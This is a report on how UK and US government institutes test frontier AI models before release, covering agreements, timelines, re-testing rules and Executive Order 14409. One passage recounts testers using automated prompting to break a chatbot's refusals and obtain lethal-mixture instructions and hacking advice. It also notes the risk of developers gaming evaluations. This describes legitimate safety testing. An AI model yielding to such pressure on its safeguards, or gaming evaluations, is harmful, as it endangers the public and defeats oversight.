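# Government testing of AI models: agreeing scope, duration, feedback and re-testing

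## How governments came to test AI models before release

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer, the company that trained it, releases it to the public or to customers. Developers have long tested their own models. Since November 2023 governments have tested some of them too, mainly frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The main government bodies doing this work are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither has a general power to demand a model, so they test what companies agree to show them, on negotiated terms that have caused friction almost from the beginning.

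In February 2024 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to the companies, reported that several companies had grown impatient with the British institute. Other outlets repeated its account within days. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the firms that had volunteered for testing and now wanted to know how long it would take and what would follow if the institute found a fault. According to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, they also wanted to know which tests the institute was running, how it would give them feedback, and whether each minor update to a model would mean repeating the whole process. These are ordinary questions for anyone about to hand an unreleased product to an outsider, but they were still unanswered three months after the companies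 agreed to take part.

The official replies did not answer them either. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson promised to share findings with developers "as appropriate" and said the government would expect them to deal with any risk before launch. In Gale's retelling, the companies' side pointed out that no law obliged the companies to change or delay anything. Both sides had a point, as the companies' earlier promises show.

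### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Part of the urgency came from the models companies were expected to release next. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the prime minister's representative at the summit told a committee a week later that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times that investment. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, which showed that a company could hold a finished model for months before release. Governments hoped to examine the next generation of models during that interval.

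Some developers had already offered early access to their models. MLex's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models* reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would share early versions for research and safety purposes.

In the summit's short statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The wording is soft throughout. Participants "acknowledged" and "noted", governments "plan" to invest in testing and to share results where they safely can,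 and tests "should" happen both before and after deployment. The statement sets no deadline for developers to provide a model, and it does not specify what access they must give, how findings should be returned or what happens if a model changes after testing. The companies complained of these gaps in February, but the gaps were already in the statement that the same companies had endorsed in November.

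In it, governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this gave the US government the main responsibility, since eight of the ten companies are American. Britain's case for testing American models rested on looser language about cooperation between governments, and on a reservation that countries where a model is in use may still protect their own citizens.

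On the same day, British officials described the outcome in much firmer words. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release, and the UK welcomed "commitments" from the companies present to let the new institute do this testing. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" and thanked the companies for deepening the "privileged access" that the UK already had to their models. But the Chair's Summary also says, more cautiously, that the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and ministers repeated this version in a written statement to UK Parliament. A developer could claim to have kept that promise by hiring a private testing firm.

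The companies said less. *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the UK government's press release at the end of the summit, includes statements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both warmly welcomed the new institute, but neither promised to give it a model before launch. In the same release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

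Readers described the agreement differently depending on which passage they relied on. UKTN (2023) reported on the day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The law firm Pinsent Masons told clients in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that government officials "will" examine the models, and counted nine companies as parties, leaving out xAI. A minister told the House of Commons that the UK had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The following May, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* traced the pledge to a voluntary commitment from before the summit and named only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

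The disagreement began to matter in practice that same month, after a committee of MPs read press reports that AISI could not access some unreleased models. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the committee wanted the government to say which models the institute had tested, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. The committee also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access, since refusal would breach "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. As the word "reported" shows, the committee still had to describe the agreement at second hand six months after the summit.

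A later dispute concerned whether testing had come before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and that August sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its safety pledge. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports *TIME* magazine's finding that Google DeepMind had not given AISI the model before deployment. The company said it had shared the model with the institute, but that could have been after deployment. Developers had signed further voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but these did not settle the argument. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described campaigners' worries that Google DeepMind was falling short by releasing models in a novel way. If a developer and its critics have not agreed on what "release" means, they can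 sincerely disagree about whether testing came before it.

Most likely, the companies did promise in general terms to let governments test new models before launch, but nobody published the details or perhaps even settled them. If so, Hogarth was right that the companies had agreed to the principle, but as they said, they had not accepted any particular procedure.

### AISI and CAISI

The British government launched AISI at the summit as the AI Safety Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to set up processes for testing the powerful models due the following year before their release. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had about two dozen researchers in February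 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. The institute tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*) and had tested over 30 by October 2025, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Both totals include tests done before and after release, so they don't show how often developers gave early access.

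On 9 February 2024, the day after Gale's article, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, in which it described itself as "not a regulator" and as a "secondary check". It said that it did not certify any system as safe, did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and took no responsibility for a developer's decision to release. The document gave companies some idea of which tests to expect by listing the types of test and the risks that interested the institute: chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. But the institute kept the details of its methods confidential, because a developer that knew them could manipulate the result. The document gave no typical duration for an evaluation and no rule for updated models.

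Legislation could have supplied what the agreement lacked. Michelle Donelan, then the responsible secretary of state, told a committee, according to UK Parliament's transcript, that there would be no AI bill in that parliamentary session, and cited the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" as evidence of progress. In February 2024 the government spoke of "future binding requirements", and by that November, under a new government, officials expected a law that would put AISI on a statutory footing, but it has not been passed. In an October 2025 answer, Narayan still described the testing as a voluntary collaboration. In a June 2026 debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer asked whether ministers would make pre-deployment testing of high-risk models compulsory.

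Developers still take part. In March 2025 the institute's director gave one explanation, that they want to learn about dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). This is plausible, although the director has an interest in its being true. It also implies that a company's willingness to take part depends on what it gets in return.

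CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, has a similar history but a different legal basis. Sunak presented the two institutes as a joint decision with Kamala Harris, then US vice-president. The American one was first called the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. According to the AI Security Institute, the two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly and to share research and access to models. Later that year, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI in 2025, and the new centre renegotiated both agreements.

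Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that all three would give models to both CAISI and AISI, but xAI may not have an agreement with AISI. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a later overview, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies with British agreements but does not mention xAI. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 has since added a separate track for models whose cyber capabilities meet a classified threshold.

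### One evaluation from start to finish

When a developer hopes to launch a model within weeks and it looks more capable than the developer's earlier ones, the developer and the government evaluator have to settle which risks the evaluator will examine, what it will receive and by when, even if they already have a general agreement. The evaluator also has to decide whether to test the model at all. In 2024 AISI said that it could not test every released model and that it chose models by estimated risk, using indicators such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

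Next, the developer opens an access window, a period before release in which the evaluator may use the model. The developer usually provides a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Training and adjustment often continue in the meantime, so the version the evaluator tests may differ from the one customers eventually get.

The developer must also decide which safeguards to leave on. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use: training the model to refuse certain requests, input and output filters, monitoring, and controls on user accounts. Whether they should be on depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

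A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In an early example, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In such a test, a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question scores the same as one that does not know the answer, so evaluators often ask for a version with its safeguards reduced or removed.

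A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's protections hold against someone trying to get past them, so the protections have to be on. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article republished by Malaysia's *The Star*, describes AISI staff asking a chatbot how to make a lethal mixture. When it declined, they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A model can do badly on one kind of evaluation and well on the other. A weak model may be fairly harmless even with flimsy safeguards, while the safety of a very capable one depends heavily on them.

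Tests tend to go from broad to narrow. In AISI's 2024 description, evaluators start with automated question sets, which are shallow but take few resources and show where to look harder. Experts then spend time with the model, probing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Evaluators may also run human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. If a model can act as an agent, planning over many steps and using software tools, evaluators also test whether it can carry out a long task largely on its own.

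The testers then analyse the results, which requires judgement. Before the Bletchley summit, AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits examined whether language models would help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. They divided an attack into tasks, scored the models on each one, and concluded that the models might help with a limited number of tasks. The institute noted that the scores rested on experts' opinions, with no comparison group of people working without a model. A developer that received such a result shortly before launch would reasonably want to know how far to rely on it.

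The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, which may fix a problem and send the model back for re-testing. The developer alone decides whether to release the model. In 2024 the British government said what it would "expect" a company to do about a serious finding, but it could do little more because the arrangement was voluntary.

The last step is publishing selected results. AISI said in 2024 that it aimed to publish some of its results but withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. In April 2026, it published findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, only six days after the model's announcement.

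## Four views on what should be agreed before testing

A developer and a government evaluator could agree on almost every step of a test in advance, or almost none. Developers mostly want dates and conditions fixed before they hand over a model. Government evaluators want to be able to change the test as they learn what the model can do. National security officials want to keep the criteria secret and see new models first, while many outside researchers and campaigners want published, legally binding terms. These groupings are loose, and OpenAI's position in particular has moved much closer to that of its critics since 2025.

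### Developers want fixed terms

An open-ended test delays release for an unknown time, so a company that volunteers for one may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for US legislation, addresses this with a legal deadline. It would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before the public release of the most capable models, once CAISI had the staff and equipment for the work. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff, hardware or any other resource, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. OpenAI does not say what would happen if the developer caused the delay, for example by handing over the model late.

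The proposal also calls for clear thresholds for when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation. Companies often release a model and then improve it in small steps, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment and considers beneficial. A full government test at every step would make this impractical. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to redact trade secrets from the safety reports they would have to publish.

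Developers would also rather deal with one government body than with several. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told POLITICO that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. OpenAI raised the same complaint about American states. Insurance Journal (2025) reported a proposal from Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to make the US institute the main point of contact between government and industry. Companies that voluntarily let the institute review their models would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models.

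The US government has since granted part of this request. According to CAISI, the commerce secretary has designated it as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. Developers have also become less insistent on a single counterpart, and several now work with both the British and the American institutes. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that working closely with institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

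David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, made the industry's argument about timing during the drafting of Executive Order 14409. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies asked for 14, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, and the final order, signed in June 2026, allows up to 30. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because developers could run the government's tests alongside their other preparations "without delaying new model releases" (quoted in full in The Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight of AI*). He also said the order was meant for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for "incremental version numbers", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. This was his account of discussions he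 had taken part in. The threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

The weak point in the developers' case is the evaluator's capacity. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. If developers may release a model once a deadline expires, an underfunded evaluator could not hold them back. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI first, but a later Congress could cut the budget and leave the deadline in place.

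The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the risks OpenAI wants CAISI to assess. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it measures. If Congress overrides state AI laws before those methods exist, the country could lose the state rules before the federal ones work.

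### Evaluators want room to adapt

Fixed terms depend on the evaluator knowing beforehand what to look for and how long it will take to find. In 2024, evaluators did not know this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told POLITICO that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The AI Security Institute acknowledged in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that "there was no playbook" for a body of its kind.

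The fullest statement of the evaluators' view is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. It describes a pilot scheme that divides the usual progression from automated tests to expert work into three tiers, with a rough duration for each:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- If these suggest a worrying gain in ability over earlier models, the evaluators spend another one to two weeks on manual work, including new methods of attack and some expert red-teaming.
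- A large jump in ability, or a troubling result from the manual work, leads to full expert red-teaming and perhaps a study with human participants, which can take several weeks.

Under this scheme the length of a test depends on what the evaluators find. Testing an unremarkable model might take two weeks, but a surprising one would need much longer, and is probably the one its developer is most eager to launch. A single fixed deadline would therefore cut short the most important tests unless it allowed enough time for the worst case.

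The institute also doubted that one test before release was enough. It preferred to test at intervals throughout a model's life: when the model overtakes the previous best during training, when the developer changes it significantly after release, and when outside developments alter what it can do. A developer might, for example, add web search or let customers train the model further. Someone unconnected with the developer might also publish a new way round the model's safeguards, making it more dangerous without any change to the model itself, so a re-testing rule based on version numbers would miss it.

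The choice of risks changed too. The institute concentrated on severe harms, on subjects where government has special expertise, and on work that others were not already doing. Within a year, its team studying effects on society had also begun studying criminal misuse. If the companies and the institute had agreed a closed list of risks at Bletchley, the team would have needed the companies' permission to add this subject.

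Before it receives a model, the institute writes down the method, the comparison results, the scoring rules and the general form of the report, and has them reviewed. This borrows from preregistration, the scientific practice of recording a study's plan before collecting data. The institute leaves only details such as the final prompts and settings until the testers have the model, because they depend on how it behaves.

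The institute wanted the agreement to leave its testing methods flexible but to set firm obligations for the developer. It asked for the version of the model meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk regularly with the developer's engineers and see the results of the developer's own tests. Finally, it wanted guarantees that developers would not log its queries, since a record of them could reveal its methods. A developer might fairly call these terms one-sided, although the institute's earlier worry about manipulated results still applied.

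Evaluators have held this position since. Hersey reported that in March 2025 the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, told a standards conference not to expect mature standards while developers were already looking ahead to more disruptive systems. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had drafted its new agreements to be flexible so that it could respond quickly to advances in AI.

### Whether a test can certify a model

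The AI Security Institute said it could not offer developers a pass at the end of testing, because the science was "too nascent" for a test to give confident assurance that a system is safe. A pass would make testing much easier for developers to plan around.

The main difficulty is that a test shows only what the model did with the prompts and tools the testers tried. A determined user may find better ones, and the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as such a user could. The institute also found that performance varied greatly between different kinds of hacking task, so results in one area may not carry over to another. And since testers cannot safely attempt the most harmful tasks, they use harmless substitutes, which may be poor guides to how a model would perform on the harmful ones.

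The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had gone further in May 2024, arguing that safety depends on the product built around a model and the people who use it, so it is not a fixed property of the model. A regulator can judge a new drug because it knows roughly how doctors will prescribe it, but a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products. In UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the institute, warned policymakers against basing decisions on evaluations alone.

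The tests can still be useful for decisions, because a bad result is more informative than a good one. If testers get a model to carry out a cyber-attack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, they may not have tried hard enough. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before launch. Fixing these was worthwhile even if the testers had missed others.

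### Security officials want secrecy and first sight

The security argument is that publishing a test's threshold could reveal some of the sensitive knowledge behind the test, and could show a developer how to keep a model just below that threshold. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers said that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these depend on "very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a model would help an attacker, an evaluator needs to know how real attackers work and where the defences are weak.

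Early government access matters because a model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever has it first. If agencies get it before release, they can have flaws in banks or power grids fixed before attackers can use the same model to find them. Executive Order 14409 follows this logic. Agencies draw up classified tests of hacking ability, and participating developers give the government any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* added that early access could also help the government's own offensive operations, an advantage officials have less reason to advertise.

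Within the administration, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, hold this view. Both pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same people said that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Outside the administration, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who criticised the White House for coming to the issue late, praised the decision to put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of classified testing, according to CyberScoop. Developers also see some value in it. Microsoft tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told Gold that CAISI adds "technical, scientific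 and national security expertise".

Secrecy also hides mistakes. Under the order, the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can notice an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests keeping the tests classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the agencies concerned, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. The checks would take some time, but the proposal shows that someone other than the evaluator can review a secret evaluation.

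### Outside critics want published terms and legal duties

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the case against voluntary testing in May 2024, when that case looked especially strong. Citing recent reporting, the institute said three of the four main developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested. Even a cooperative company usually let evaluators only send prompts to a model, without seeing the data behind it. The company might then release a different version, a danger the institute called "bait-and-switch". The institute wanted the law to guarantee access to models, training data and documentation, and to let regulators block a release that looked too dangerous. It warned that this would be expensive, because established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that the industry might have to pay part of the cost.

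AISI's access has improved a good deal since then, which weakens the complaint that companies refuse it. The CEPA overview quotes a more recent Ada Lovelace Institute assessment that credits AISI with "world-leading work". But the complaint that voluntary terms can change at any time has, if anything, grown stronger, and in recent American examples the uncertainty comes from the government. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to renegotiate their agreements under a new administration. White House officials also had CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times.

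Some critics also want the government to publish more about its testing. The White House has kept its testing framework under the order confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to say whether a test took place. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CBS News that the public had "a right to know" how the government interprets the law here. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details must stay classified because attackers could use them, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It argues that secrecy invites suspicions of favouritism when a company passes and political revenge when it fails.

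### Voluntary or binding

Critics of voluntary testing don't all want a licensing system. Samir Jain, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CyberScoop he was glad the order tried to avoid one, because he feared an administration could use testing to punish companies for political reasons. Warner had a similar worry. Gulf News reported that officials believed Sacks supported the first draft of the order, but that the night before the planned signing he began to raise concerns that the voluntary review might one day become compulsory. He then reportedly warned the president that the measure would slow innovation and hurt the US in its race with China.

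Supporters of binding rules reply that the companies with most to hide are the most likely to stay out of voluntary testing. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, said that the leading developers should not be "operating on the honor system". She wanted the government to accredit private organisations to work inside the companies and alert enforcers when the companies fell short, rather than test every model itself.

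Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described a stricter system that governments could build in stages. At first developers would share their own test results, and then independent bodies would test the models as well. In time, regulators might decide whether a high-risk model could go on sale. If the tests did not show such a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more testing, stronger safeguards or further training. To make companies comply, governments could allow advanced chips to be supplied only to companies that accepted oversight.

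OpenAI has moved towards this side. In March 2025 it offered voluntary review in exchange for relief from state laws. By June 2026 it was proposing compulsory evaluation, and in September Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI systems speeding up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI still wants federal law to override state rules on the same risks. Also in September, senators including Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

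The case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for compulsory approval. An evaluator can make good use of early access even with immature methods, as the GPT-5 test suggests. A regulator that had to certify every model as safe would need a science that does not yet exist. A narrower power to delay a model after testers had demonstrated a specific danger would avoid much of that problem, though not Jain's worry about political misuse. Compulsory access also has limits, because a law can make a company hand over a model more easily than it can produce the frank conversations with engineers that AISI also wants.

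### Where the views part

Some of the disagreements are smaller than they sound. Developers and evaluators both want the company to receive findings privately before anyone publishes them, and critics who call for openness do not generally want unrepaired flaws made public. Developers don't want a full test for every minor update, and AISI never proposed one. It referred to "significant" changes, so the two sides still have to settle which changes are significant. Certification also causes confusion. OpenAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute both support certifying outside evaluators, which assesses the testers' competence and guarantees nothing about any model. OpenAI also wants developers to publish the evaluation's findings and say how they responded, which is close to the duty to respond that critics have asked for.

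The main conflicts arise when a test runs late or something goes wrong. If a test is unfinished on the agreed date, OpenAI would let the developer go ahead with the release, whereas an evaluator following up a worrying result would want more time. If the test reveals a serious danger, OpenAI would still leave the decision to the developer, while the Ada Lovelace Institute would give a regulator the power to stop the release. Security officials and outside critics also disagree about whether the public may see the criteria. Governments cannot all be first to receive a new model, and Clegg and the American security officials would both put the United States ahead of Britain, though for quite different reasons.

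## Which models are tested, and for which risks

Government evaluators can't test every new model for every danger, so someone has to decide which models to test and for which dangers. AISI has mostly made these choices itself, within the limits of what developers will give it. The United States has had a formal process since June 2026, but it covers only hacking, and its central criterion is classified.

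### How Executive Order 14409 selects a model

President Trump signed the AI cybersecurity order on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because it was so good at finding software flaws. Much of the order is about defending government computers, but Section 3 matters most to developers, as the law firm briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) points out.

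Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the process starts with a test. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models' scores. While designing the benchmarking process, they had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST, CAISI's parent body.

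A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its hacking ability reaches a certain threshold. The order gives no figure for this threshold and doesn't mention a model's size or training cost. The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The director doesn't have to consult NIST about the threshold, although NIST has a say in designing the benchmark and already tests models by agreement with developers.

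The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. It comes straight after a phrase about determining the threshold, so it most naturally means that the NSA's director sets the threshold. It could also mean that the director decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as covering both, which is probably how it works in practice, since the order names nobody else to designate individual models.

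A developer can then ask the government whether a model qualifies, even while the model is still under development. The order sets no deadline for the answer. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could mean a detailed explanation or only a yes or no. If the model qualifies, the developer can start the access period of up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners.

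Designation also marks a model as useful for defence. The order directs CISA to help public bodies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this approach to the treatment of lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses.

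### Whether the process is voluntary

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Latham & Watkins' client briefing, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, accordingly described the arrangement as "expressly voluntary".

Events that same month made this look doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events together amount to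 licensing without a law. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

None of this technically breaches the clause, which only stops officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for a licence. Export controls rest on other law. The events took place before the administration finished the testing framework in August, so they show little about how designation works, but they do show what can happen to a developer that displeases the government. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (*Wall Street Journal*) that industry executives have said it would be risky to skip the voluntary review, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards.

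A developer that disagreed with its designation would have little recourse under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court. It could refuse to take part, but after June it would have to consider the possible consequences of refusing.

### Which models the August framework covers

A White House official confirmed in August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Most of what outsiders know about its scope comes from unnamed people familiar with a meeting between officials and AI companies on 4 August.

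They told Ramkumar that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Customers use a closed model through its developer's service and never receive a copy. Open-weight models are exempt. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told American companies that the exemption also covered their Chinese rivals' open-weight models.

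The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it, so an open-weight model arguably needs testing before release more than a closed one does. The best argument for the exemption is that open models have been less capable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and AISI reported that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. This argument holds only while open models remain behind. Evaluators can also download an open-weight model without asking anyone, but only after its release, when the developer can no longer withhold it.

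Officials had other reasons too. Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to submit its unreleased model to a classified American test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models, so it also has a commercial reason to object when cheaper rivals are not reviewed.

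The phrase "state of the art" is a further difficulty because it sets a relative standard. The people who spoke to Ramkumar expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX, and they thought developers and the White House might interpret it differently. As the best models improve, a model that would have qualified in June might no longer qualify in December, though it would be just as useful to an attacker. Exempting that model is reasonable if defenders have already used earlier models to fix the flaws it can find, but dangerous otherwise.

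A fixed line would have the opposite fault. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that pace, even minor models would soon cross a line drawn for the best models of 2026. Outsiders can't tell which kind of line the classified threshold is, or whether it matches the description given at the meeting. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still counted the framework's coverage among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent judgements.

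### How AISI, CAISI and the EU choose

In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models across a wide range of tasks. It used computing power as one rough indicator, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. AISI acknowledged that this could miss some dangerous systems. For example, a developer with better training methods may get more ability from the same computing power. AISI hoped to develop a more reliable way of spotting models that might make a worrying jump in capability.

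The need for developers' consent further limits which models AISI can test. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, later wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he also pointed to the institute's "long-standing arrangements" with major developers.

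CAISI's practice is harder to describe. The early American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered "major new models", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and a developer and an official could easily disagree about what counts as major. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the total doesn't show how it chose them. It can also evaluate models outside the order's framework, as it did with Kimi K3.

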